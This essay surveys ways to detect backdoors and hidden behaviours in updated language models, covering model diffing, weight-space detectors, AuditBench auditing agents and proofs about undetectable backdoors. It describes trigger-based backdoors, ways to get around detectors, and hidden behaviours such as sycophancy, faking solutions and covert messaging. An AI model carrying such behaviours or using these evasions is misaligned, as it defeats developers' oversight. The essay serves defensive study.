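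The lens seems least reliable when a little bad data is mixed into a larger set, so this result is promising. But the judge's standards were loose. One answer it counted as harmful advised the user to befriend the husband before leaving.

Another experiment is closer to an ordinary update. OLMo 2 1B is an open model whose developers trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. On one prompt that asked for a hurtful remark about a birthday party, the model refused all 50,000 times before this training and complied about once in 100 times after it. When the training was 5% complete, the model still refused all 50,000 times under ordinary sampling, but the amplified model complied once in 25. With amplification, a developer could have noticed the change almost at the start of the run. The change was minor, and the evidence comes from a single prompt.

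### Artifacts of amplification

The amplified model complied four times as often as the fully trained one eventually did, so Goodfire presents the method as a way to find unwanted behavior, not to measure how common it is. Nobody trained the amplified model or will release it, and some of its misbehavior may be unique to it. In the example above, the arithmetic would be the same if the harmful word had become more likely through an accident of training that no user would notice. A tester who finds something alarming still has to show that the unamplified candidate can do it too.

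As with the other measures, developers would also need results from harmless updates, here to learn how often exaggeration alone makes a model misbehave.

A large α can also make the text incoherent. Kocher and colleagues point out that if the relevant tokens are unlikely enough, this may happen before α is large enough to make them appear. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it compares the models on existing text instead of generating new text. But it produces a list of tokens, while amplification produces whole answers that a reviewer can read and judge. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes another method that generates text from amplified logit differences, and argues that earlier comparisons with a base model failed to isolate the unusual behavior auditors are looking for.

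The right α varies widely. Goodfire used 0.3 for the medical advice, 1 for the sleeper agent and 20 for OLMo, because the logits had changed by different amounts. A review threshold such as "more than 1% harmful answers at α = 1" would treat updates unequally, because the same α shifts the logits much more for a large update than for a small one. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) suggests a better scale, the KL divergence between the amplified model and the original. Six fine-tuned versions of one model, tested with the same prompt for the same failure, had roughly similar failure rates at the same KL divergence.

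A developer could apply this by amplifying the candidate and several harmless updates to the same KL divergence, then comparing how often each misbehaves. But the six versions in that study were amplified in the opposite direction, away from the fine-tuned model and past the original, to bring back failures that fine-tuning had suppressed. The rates may not match as closely for failures that an update has introduced.

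## Reading a backdoor from the change in weights

A backdoor is in a model's weights whether or not anyone enters its trigger. A developer who has both versions of the model can subtract one set of weights from the other without running either, so the comparison doesn't depend on which prompts are in a test set. It is hard, though, to tell which of the billions of changed weights belong to the backdoor.

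### The size of a change

The crudest approach is to measure the size of the change, usually with the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A weight matrix W turns an activation a into W a, so changing the matrix by ΔW changes the output by ΔW a. The Frobenius norm of ΔW does not depend on which activations the model produces.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. Ordinary text always produces (1, 0), and only the trigger produces (0, 1).

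| Update | Rows of ΔW | Size | Effect on ordinary text | Effect on the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small harmless update | (0.5, 0), (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Backdoor alone | (0, 0), (0, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Large harmless update | (5, 0), (0, 0) | 5.00 | 5 | 0 |
| Large update with the backdoor | (5, 0), (0, 0.5) | 5.02 | 5 | 0.5 |

The first two updates are the same size, although users would notice only the first. Adding the backdoor to the large update increases its size by just 0.5%, far less than the likely variation between harmless updates. A large change in weights may even have no effect. For example, consistently reordering a model's internal dimensions changes nearly every matrix but not the model's answers.

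### A measure that failed on a larger model

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested a more refined measure of size. LoRA is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, or adapter, for each matrix, so the adapter is the weight change. Lelle trained adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B to recognize prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack a model. Lelle added poisoned examples to the 546 genuine ones. In each poisoned example, an attack followed the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and had the label "benign". With 25 poisoned examples, the model labeled every attack that contained the phrase as benign. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts was 95.7%, the same as without poisoned examples.

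Lelle measured the size of the change in each of 196 matrices, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and scored each adapter by the standard deviation of these sizes. All 30 poisoned adapters scored higher than all four clean ones, but the lowest poisoned score was only 1% above the highest clean score. If a developer set the review threshold at the highest of four clean scores, a fifth clean adapter would have a one in five chance of exceeding it.

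The measure may not respond to the backdoor itself. An adapter with 10 poisoned examples, too few for the trigger phrase to work, scored higher than the average adapter with 15. Perhaps the score rises when some training examples contradict the rest, which could also happen in a legitimate update.

On the 7B version of the same model, 11 of 19 poisoned adapters scored below the highest-scoring clean one. The random seed, which determines an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training data, affected the score more than poisoning did. Lelle tried 19 weight statistics, and the best detected only nine of the 19 backdoors without a false alarm. The larger model was also easier to poison. Fifteen poisoned examples produced an average attack success rate of 96%, compared with 31% on the smaller model.

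On Llama 3.2 1B, the original statistic was close to chance, but several others perfectly separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones. With so few adapters, a meaningless statistic would separate them perfectly one time in ten, whether the poisoned adapters scored higher or lower, and Lelle had 19 statistics to choose from. A threshold also doesn't carry over between training settings, such as adapter rank (the number of separate directions in which an adapter can change a matrix). Lelle's threshold for rank 16 missed every backdoor at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32.

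Lelle had more success putting various phrases in front of the attacks and looking for phrases that made the adapters fail unusually often. A threshold from the 1.5B model classified every adapter correctly in small checks on the other two models, though each check included only one clean adapter. The method worked because the adapters also responded to phrases similar to the trigger, such as other RFC numbers. When Lelle used the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X", which resembled none of the test phrases, the main statistic failed entirely.

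These backdoors did come with a legitimate update, since the adapters also learned a real task. But that task had only a few hundred examples and two possible answers, so the update was much narrower than the changes in a new version of a chatbot.

### Directions instead of size

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look at the directions of the change, using singular value decomposition. This breaks a weight change into parts:

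ΔW = σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one pattern in the input, v, by adding a multiple of one direction, u, to the output. The singular value σ is the part's strength, and the strongest part comes first. For the large update with the backdoor in the table above, the first part is the harmless change, with a strength of 5, and the second is the backdoor, with a strength of 0.5. The decomposition separates the two changes this neatly only because they are at right angles in the example.

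Zhong and Raghunathan take the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer. They run the model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. When a new conversation produces a similarity outside any of these ranges, the monitor flags the conversation and widens the range to include the new value.

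False positives become rarer as traffic accumulates. After n − 1 ordinary conversations, the next one has a 2/n chance of setting a new minimum or maximum in a given direction. With t directions, the chance of a false flag is at most about 2t/n. For 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, this bound is 4%. The measured rates were mostly below 1%, probably because an odd conversation tends to be extreme in several directions at once.

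All the backdoored models were versions of Llama 2 7B that complied with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Zhong and Raghunathan also tested models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" a subject. For these models, the inputs to detect were questions about that subject.

| Model | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged by the end of the answer | False positives on ordinary chat |
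|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, one trigger word | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| LoRA, "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| LoRA, any of three trigger words | 27% | 67% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, one trigger word | 100% | 100% | 0.56% |
| Full fine-tuning, either of two trigger words | 93% | 93% | 0.60% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Unlearned Harry Potter | 86% | 91% | 1.79% |
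| Unlearned hazardous biology and hacking | 34% | 36% | 0.74% |
| Unlearned harmful content | 89% | 95% | 0.90% |

Zhong and Raghunathan write in their introduction that the monitor flags 93% to 100% of triggered completions in all nine backdoor setups, but their results include a rate of 67%. They suspect that this model did badly because two of its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary conversations. When they trained another model with rarer words, the rates rose to 53% and 70%, so common trigger words explain only part of the problem.

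Zhong and Raghunathan also removed the flagged directions from the activations of the model that had unlearned hazardous biology, and it regained 77% of the performance it had lost on a test of that subject. A developer who has judged a model safe because it lacks dangerous knowledge could use this method to check whether an update removed the knowledge or only suppressed it.

### A backdoor inside safety training

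The fully fine-tuned models are easy cases, because half of their 1,252 training examples contained trigger words and they learned little else from the update. The five models trained with poisoned reinforcement learning are closer to a real release. Zhong and Raghunathan compared them with the original pretrained Llama 2, so the weight change included their safety training as well as the backdoor. The monitor still flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts in each model.

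A simpler monitor that flagged prompts when the two models' activations were unusually far apart caught 97% of triggered prompts in one of these models but only 11.5% in another. Safety training had also changed the activations, sometimes more than the backdoor had. Examining directions separately can therefore find a backdoor that a single measure of size would miss.

This is the best evidence in these studies that weights can reveal a backdoor in a larger update. But in one of the five models, a direction that clearly separated triggered prompts from the others ranked only 12th in its matrix. Zhong and Raghunathan kept 20 directions per matrix. An update that taught the model much more could push a weak backdoor below that cutoff, and keeping more directions would produce more false positives.

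### Monitoring and review before release

Like Anthropic's detector for sleeper agents, the monitor has nothing to detect until somebody enters the trigger, so it is mainly useful after release. It might catch the first person to use the backdoor, but staff would have to follow up that first flag, because the monitor then widens its range and might not flag the next use.

To examine models without a known trigger, Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They got the directions by comparing each chat model with its pretrained version. For each direction, they gave GPT-5.1 a sample of the conversations with the most extreme values and asked for a description of at most ten words.

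Llama had the largest share of directions related to mathematics. Qwen had 26 related to emojis, while the other two had one or two each. Only Qwen had directions related to politics, and one description mentioned Chinese political essays. All three had a few for writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney, which surprised the researchers. In a follow-up test with 50 prompts that suited emojis, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

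OLMo's training data is public, so the researchers could check it. Politics made up 3.7% of one part of the data but had no direction of its own, while Midjourney made up 0.13% and had three. The amount of training data on a subject is evidently a poor guide to how visible the subject is in the weights. This is mildly encouraging, since someone implanting a backdoor would probably use few examples.

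However, Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge that this audit cannot find a backdoor if none of the conversations contains the trigger. Computing the directions requires no text, but explaining them does, so rare triggers are still a problem at that step. They also concede that an attacker could defeat the method by shuffling the model's internal dimensions, although the weight change would then be large enough to reveal the tampering.

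### Naming the trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to explain the weight change without any such conversations, by testing every token in the vocabulary against it. If fine-tuning taught a model to react to one word, the change in the matrices that read it should affect that word unusually strongly.

First, Khilar runs the trusted original model to find the typical activation x(k) for each token k at each layer, averaged over five neutral sentence openings. The raw score for a token is the average of ‖ΔW x(k)‖ over the matrices that receive this activation. These scores mostly reflect the original model, since the token scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78.

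Khilar therefore compares the suspect with several clean fine-tunes of the same original:

z(k) = (score in the suspect − average score in clean comparisons) / standard deviation in clean comparisons.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one token scores 9 in the suspect model, with a clean average of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, while another scores 3, with a clean average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The first has the higher raw score, but its z is only 0.5, while the second's is 10. The method takes each token's highest z over several early layers and returns the top token that consists of at least three letters. In a direct comparison, the standardized scores identified all three triggers, while the raw scores identified none.

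The test models answered questions about capital cities. When a prompt began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", they agreed with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. For that trigger, the method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. It returned part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The result is more convincing because Khilar fixed the scoring method before creating these triggers and because the training data contained similar harmless phrases as decoys.

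The method returns a top token for every model, even a clean one, so a developer would also need a threshold for the score. Khilar sets it at the highest score from clean models left out of the calibration. This threshold flagged every backdoor, but also two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each weight change to a typical size removed both false alarms. The corresponding test on a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, had no false alarms, but its threshold depended on a single clean model.

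An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar trained backdoors with an added penalty on the trigger's score, and the method failed on both triggers at every penalty strength. The backdoor still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary questions didn't fall. The trigger still ranked first in at least one of the individual places Khilar examined in the network. Reporting the top-ranked token from each place would have found it, but nobody has measured how many false alarms this would cause.

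Another successful attack kept the first 13 layers fixed while training the backdoor, then filled them with random noise of a normal size. The method found none of the eight backdoors hidden this way, and all of them still worked.

Khilar tested the full method only on models with up to half a billion parameters. In every backdoored model, one in eight training examples contained the trigger, and the legitimate part of the update covered only 171 capital-city questions. Making five or six clean fine-tunes takes little compute at this scale. For a large chatbot, the clean fine-tunes would probably have to be about as broad as the real update, or the update's new subjects could stand out just as a trigger does.

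Other detectors that read only weights give less information, since they just classify a model as clean or poisoned. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, but leaves testing against attackers who adapt to the detector for future work. Khilar points out that such classifiers need labeled examples, in one case 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each original model. A developer has plenty of past updates but would probably have to create the poisoned examples. Khilar also cites the final report of TrojAI, a US government research program, which found that weight analysis performs significantly worse on large, complex models.

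### Finding prompts near the trigger

The activation-matched fine-tuning of Haselhorst and colleagues makes up for some of what weights lack by giving a reviewer whole sentences to read. It trains a clean model to match the suspect model's activations, then ranks prompts by how much the two models' activations still differ. The method found prompts related to a sleeper agent's trigger.

Besides the sleeper agent, the researchers tested their own backdoors in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The top-ten score in the table is again 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.02 or less for a random one. The last two columns give the remaining difference in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. A near miss resembles the trigger but does not set off the backdoor.

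| What sets off the backdoor | Top-ten score | Trigger | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive love of Harry Potter | 0.74 | 204 | 3.7 |
| Emotional vulnerability | 0.62 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Openly racist prompts | 0.54 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| A federal employee asking for a policy position | 0.32 | 7.0 | 3.7 |

A calm question about Hogwarts could therefore lead a reviewer to the Harry Potter backdoor without setting it off. The method is less convincing for the racist and emotional prompts, where near misses hardly differed from ordinary text. The good top-ten scores for those prompts may come from groups that contain the trigger itself. These triggers are also broad subjects or attitudes, which a varied set of prompts is likely to cover.

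Ninety percent of the training data for these four models was ordinary instructions and answers, and about 5% set off the backdoor. This mix resembles a legitimate update with a backdoor in it more than Khilar's test does, although the ordinary data probably taught an already fine-tuned model very little. As a control, the researchers used the same prompts for every suspect, so questions about Harry Potter should rank high for only one of them. The control shows that the ranking depends on the backdoor, but it doesn't measure how often harmless updates would cause false alarms.

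### A scanner that needs only one model

Microsoft researchers describe a scanner in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) that examines a single model, so it needs no reviewed version for comparison. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner tries to make the model reproduce poisoned training examples it has memorized. It then looks for strings that recur in this text and ranks them as possible triggers by how they affect the model's outputs and its attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens. The scanner has to run the suspect model but not retrain it, and it requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behavior.

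Khilar reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false positives, using 510 settings for generating text. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, it reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models whose hidden behavior was writing insecure code. It may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context, particularly if someone has trained the model not to respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger.

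The scanner's great advantage is that a reviewer can test the candidate phrases it produces. If one makes the model misbehave, the developer has good reason to order a full review and doesn't have to decide how large a difference is too large. The reviewed version would still help, because the developer could enter the same phrase there to see whether the update introduced the problem.

But the scanner works only if the model has memorized some of its poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of memorization in a backdoored model they had trained. Their own method could strengthen that evidence, so a developer who has both versions could reasonably use the two methods together.

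## What a fresh review finds once it is ordered

A review threshold helps only if the review it triggers can find the problem. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an AI agent could identify hidden behaviors in 56 test models. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in 58% of runs, but in fewer than a third of runs on models that had learned their behavior from example conversations.

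### Two chances to miss

To catch an implanted behavior, a developer needs the candidate version to cross the review threshold and the review to find the behavior:

P(caught) = P(crosses the threshold) × P(review finds it, given that it crossed).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of harmful updates cross the threshold and reviewers find the problem in 30% of those. The developer then catches 27% of harmful updates (0.9 × 0.3). Sending every harmful update to review would raise this only to 30%, while doubling the rate at which reviewers find the problem would raise it to 54%.

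Developers have to measure the review's success rate on updates that crossed the threshold, because these may be easier to review than the rest. Suppose half of all harmful updates change behavior broadly. All of them cross the threshold, and reviewers find the problem in 80% of them. The other half change behavior only under a narrow condition. Only 10% of these cross, and reviewers find the problem in 5% of the ones that do. The developer then catches about 40% of harmful updates overall, but only one in 200 of the narrow ones.

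A review that misses a hidden behavior can also make it harder to detect later. Once the candidate passes, it becomes the new reviewed version, so both versions in every later comparison have the behavior. In the first example, this happens to 63% of harmful updates (0.9 × 0.7), while only 10% go unreviewed.

A reviewer can notice that something is wrong without finding out what it is. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes a test in which AI models had to pick out a tampered language model from its weights, without running it. Frontier models could often tell which model was suspicious, but not what it did.

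### Fourteen hidden behaviors

Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviors. They used two ways of teaching each behavior and two ways of hiding it, which produced 56 models. Half of the models learned from 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which showed the behavior. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model that had the behavior.

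Many of the models then described their behavior when asked. To stop this, the researchers used an automated questioner to collect these confessions, then rewrote them to remove the admission. They trained half of the models on the rewritten answers with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They trained the other half with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also trains a model away from the original confessions. KTO made the models harder to audit.

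The behaviors range from broad dispositions to ones that depend on a narrow condition:

| What the behavior depends on | Behaviors |
|---|---|
| Little beyond an ordinary conversation | Flattering the user; promoting itself; encouraging emotional attachment; growing peppier as the conversation continues; giving way to users who are wrong |
| A subject or task | Withholding information from users who might harm animals; defending the dignity of objects; favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions; doubting AI regulation when discussing particular laws; inventing citations about AI safety; leaving loopholes in reward functions; faking solutions to impossible programming problems |
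| A particular user or purpose | Giving only praise to Anthropic researchers; hiding messages about AI welfare in what it takes to be synthetic training data |

In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) checked how often some of these models show their behavior in answers to general chat prompts. Flattery appeared in over 80% of answers, and favoritism toward Anthropic researchers in about 0.01%. At the lower rate, a tester would need roughly 30,000 ordinary prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once.

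Flattery would probably raise a behavioral distance and be obvious to a reviewer, but the favoritism would do neither. A reviewer could still think of trying different employers, but is unlikely to think of a trigger made of ten random letters. None of the 14 behaviors in AuditBench has such an arbitrary trigger, so it is an easier test than finding a well-hidden backdoor.

### What the agent found

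The investigating agent runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can chat with the model under investigation and set its system prompt, and in most runs it also has one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent makes ten guesses, and the run counts as a success if any of them identifies the hidden behavior. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model in each of 13 configurations.

Several tools need only the model's outputs. Prefilling supplies the first words of an answer. User sampling has the model write the user's message, and text completion has it continue text outside any chat. Petri, an automated auditing program, holds many conversations in advance and gives the agent summaries of the 50 most suspicious. In the "bulk" versions below, a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts, runs them and returns the results.

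| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Outputs | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | Outputs | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | Outputs | 30.9% |
| Bulk prefilling | Outputs | 51.6% |
| Bulk user sampling | Outputs | 53.2% |
| Bulk text completion | Outputs | 58.0% |
| Steering toward honesty | Activations | 22.3% |

Four other tools used the model's internals. Sparse autoencoders and the Logit Lens helped little. Activation oracles (language models trained to describe activations in words) and steering with a direction derived from prefilled confessions did better. Each beat ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviors, but neither matched the bulk tools.

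How a model learned its behavior and was trained to hide it affected the agent's success at least as much as the choice of tool. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that learned the behavior from documents and were trained to hide it with SFT, but in only 22.2% on models that learned it from conversations and were trained to hide it with KTO. In the second group, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Bulk text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents. Since its overall rate was 58%, its rate on the models trained on conversations must have been about 31%.

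If 90% of harmful updates crossed the threshold, review at these rates would catch between 20% of all harmful updates, with an average tool on the hardest group, and 78%, with the best tool on the easiest. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which group best resembles future frontier models. Ordinary chatbot training relies heavily on example conversations, so the lower figures seem the safer assumption.

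A real review would involve people, more time and several tools at once, unlike this test. But the agent in the test knew there was a behavior to find and was allowed to be wrong nine times out of ten. Every model had a hidden behavior, so the results don't show how often the agent would flag a harmless update as a problem.

Running the same review again may not help much. Three independent attempts with a 30% chance each would succeed 66% of the time, but an agent's attempts share blind spots. With ordinary chat, the agent identified the concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs but rarely found the favoritism toward Anthropic researchers. With bulk user sampling, it found the favoritism in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. The models had invented users who worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to test how the models treated people from different companies.

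Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, studied 19 other test models and found that the Logit Lens revealed more about those that had kept more of the original model's general abilities. Its poor results in AuditBench may therefore be partly due to side effects of how AuditBench's models were trained.

### The tool-to-agent gap

Sometimes a tool produced the right clue and the agent still failed, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. A review's chance of success is therefore the chance that the tool surfaces the clue multiplied by the chance that the agent then uses it well. If those chances were 75% and 40% (again invented figures), the review would succeed 30% of the time.

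The gap exists partly because agents underuse their tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, agents never used it. When given prefilling, they often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway. The bulk versions helped because they left less of this work to the agent.

Tools can also distract the agents that use them. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from them, such as self-preservation. Steering models toward honesty made them admit to faults they did not have, and it lowered the agent's success rate by 11 percentage points on the models that were easiest to audit.

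The hardest step is turning a clue into the right hypothesis. For the model that faked solutions to programming problems, the sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming, so the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. For another model, Petri's summaries directly described its growing enthusiasm, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

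This matters for model diffing, which often produces lists of tokens or latents. If a developer orders a review because of such a list, the reviewers may not understand it. They would probably do better with a set of prompts based on the list, along with both versions' responses.

### Reviewing without the reviewed version

No agent in AuditBench had the original model to compare with. The researchers used model diffing on three of the models, but only to check for side effects of training, and found invented facts and off-topic remarks, among other things. AuditBench therefore doesn't show how much better a reviewer would do with access to both versions, as a developer has.

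Other studies don't settle this either. Minder's team and Kocher's team each used an investigating agent that could question both models. But Kocher's comparison agent could also question both and lacked only the list of changed tokens, so Kocher's experiment measured the value of the list, not of access to the original model.

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, fine-tune hundreds of copies of the original model, each with a known behavior, then train one small add-on, or adapter, that makes every copy describe its own behavior. A developer could build an adapter from the reviewed version and attach it to each candidate. On AuditBench, the same kind of agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. That lead is uncertain, because bulk text completion reached 58% in AuditBench's revised results.

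Their work also suggests that if a review misses a behavior, later reviews might be less likely to find it. They tested two behaviors that the models never admitted to without an adapter. When the behavior was new since the adapter's training, models with one described it in 22% and 26% of answers. When it had already been in the original model, the rates fell to 8% and 10%.

In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) compare the two versions more directly. They fine-tune a small share of each model's weights on blatant examples of a suspected behavior. A model that already has the behavior in hidden form should learn to show it faster.

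Researchers tested fine-tuning as a way to detect hidden behavior in five models that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would check their answers. Ten standard ways of eliciting the behavior could not distinguish these models from harmless controls, but fine-tuning 5% of the weights distinguished all five without using the trigger. The method also separated seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, although the fine-tuning examples were only related to the hidden behaviors. The researchers had picked models whose behavior was fairly clear beforehand, and they have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. A reviewer would still have to guess the behavior, but that is often easier than guessing a trigger.

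### Training records as a reason for review

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that audits based on outputs alone rarely uncovered a narrow secret loyalty, while checks of the training data did better.

A trigger that never occurs in the test prompts may still occur in the examples that taught the model to respond to it, so a developer could order a review based on the training records even if the behavioral distance is small. The developer would need to check only the data added since the last full review.

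Reviewers who had the suspicious examples would also know what to look for. In the earlier example, the developer caught one in 200 of the narrow updates. Suppose a data check flags 60% of these updates, independently of the threshold, and reviewers who have the flagged examples find the problem 80% of the time. The developer would then catch 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the updates, plus a negligible share of the rest. These numbers are invented too, but they illustrate how a data check can be so valuable by raising both the chance of a review and the chance that the review succeeds.

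Some of the models in AuditBench kept writing after the end of their answer and invented the user's reply. The researchers noticed this only when they scanned 11,060 of the agent's transcripts and found it in a fifth of them, almost all from models trained with KTO. The training data caused the fault, because an average of 11.2% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments. A simple data check of who was speaking in each example would have revealed the problem before training.

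Harmful data does not always look harmful, though. The model that became fond of cats was trained only on numbers, so a check of the content would have found nothing. A record of which model generated those numbers might still have given grounds for review. Shenoy and colleagues also tested nine models that had learned to answer harmful requests in code, from data that was either harmless or encrypted. With the adapter, an automated procedure identified the loss of refusals in 58% of runs, although the adapter's reports never mentioned the code. A developer who found unexplained encrypted text in the records could justify a review without decoding it.

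The developer could have the training software record every batch of data in a log that the people running the training can't edit, which would make it harder for an employee to delete incriminating examples. If the log and the stored dataset didn't match, the candidate would need a fresh review whatever its behavioral distance. Anthropic's plan to log its development work and search the logs could serve this purpose if a suspicious entry counted as a reason for review.

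## What can be proved about the limits of detection

Mathematicians have proved that no practical method can detect certain backdoors, including methods not yet invented. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known proofs. One applies to any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) when the reviewer can only compare outputs. The other applies even when the reviewer can read the weights, but only to small networks of a special design, which do not include fine-tuned language models.

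### "Efficient" and "indistinguishable"

These proofs rely on cryptography, which protects secrets only against people with limited computing power, because anyone with unlimited time could find a secret key by trying every possibility. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, so a computer that tried a trillion per second would need about 10^19 years to try them all.

A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length. If the time grows with the cube of the length, doubling the key from 128 to 256 bits makes the method take eight times as long, while trying every key would take 2^128 times as long. An attacker can therefore make a secret impractical to find, with little extra computation, by choosing a longer key.

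Suppose a reviewer receives a model that is equally likely to be honest or backdoored and has to say which it is. The two kinds of model are indistinguishable if every efficient method's advantage over guessing shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other power of 1/n as the key length n grows. Total variation measures the advantage of the best possible method with unlimited computing power, so it can be large even when the two kinds of model are indistinguishable.

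### A backdoor that comparing outputs can't find

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to work out how to change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The changes are different for each application, and only someone with the key can work them out.

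They prove that such a backdoor exists for every training procedure, and that without the key, no efficient method can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on them.

If the candidate is the reviewed version plus this backdoor, any behavioral distance the reviewer measures will almost certainly be zero. In the earlier example of 200 past updates, the side effects of an employee's backdoor raised an update's distance from 0.06 to 0.065. This kind of backdoor would leave it at 0.06. Using more prompts, keeping them secret or choosing very sensitive ones, such as border inputs, would not help. Seeing some triggered inputs wouldn't help anyone produce new ones either, so a developer who blocked one trigger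 would still be exposed to others.

The proof concerns classifiers, but an LLM that always picks the most likely next token is in effect a classifier, so something similar should be possible for LLMs. The attacker would have to build the mechanism into the network, though, rather than teach it by fine-tuning.

A reviewer with both sets of weights has a better chance of detecting the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the mechanism from someone who examines the network, and they accept that such a person may notice it. A developer could see that the candidate has parts that fine-tuning would not have added. But even with the weights, no efficient method can find an input that triggers the backdoor, so the reviewer would have to reject the update without seeing it misbehave.

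### A backdoor that reading the weights can't find

In their stronger result, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient method can distinguish the backdoored network from one trained honestly by the same procedure, even if the reviewer has the complete network, the training data and the random numbers used in training.

The proof covers two kinds of network with a single hidden layer: a random-feature network that uses cosines and a simple network that uses ReLU. In both, the first layer's weights are random and fixed, and training sets only the output layer. The attacker follows the normal training procedure on genuine data and tampers only with the random numbers. The result for cosine networks assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same assumption.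 The result for ReLU networks assumes that finding a hidden cluster in a random graph is hard.

This attack would also get past a check of the training records, since the data would be genuine and the log would match it. An employee could record the rigged random numbers accurately, because they look random. To prevent this, the developer would have to keep the employee from choosing the numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having the verifier supply them or having several servers generate them jointly.

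*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to networks with many layers. The first layer must still be random and fixed, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences too much. Under these conditions, the total variation between honest and backdoored networks is small, so even unlimited computing power hardly helps detection. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the total variation is roughly √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. If it compresses a million numbers into 100, the total variation is about 0.01, and the best possible guesser would be right about 50.5% of the time.

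Their backdoor lets its owner make two very different inputs look almost the same to the network, which could help a dangerous input pass for a harmless one. They also point out that in the 2022 work's cosine network, someone without the key can find more effective misleading inputs than the backdoor provides, so the key gives its owner no special power.

### Whether the reviewed version helps

Neither white-box proof covers the case where a reviewer has an honest earlier version of the same model. Whether that version would help depends on how the developer made the candidate.

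The earlier version does not help the reviewer if the developer trained the candidate from scratch with new random numbers. All the weights differ, as they would between two honest training runs. The reviewer could have trained another honest network for comparison, and the proof already covers that case.

If the developer started from the reviewed version and retrained only the output layer, the random first layer should be identical in both versions. The attacker would have had to change that layer, so comparing the two files would reveal the tampering in seconds.

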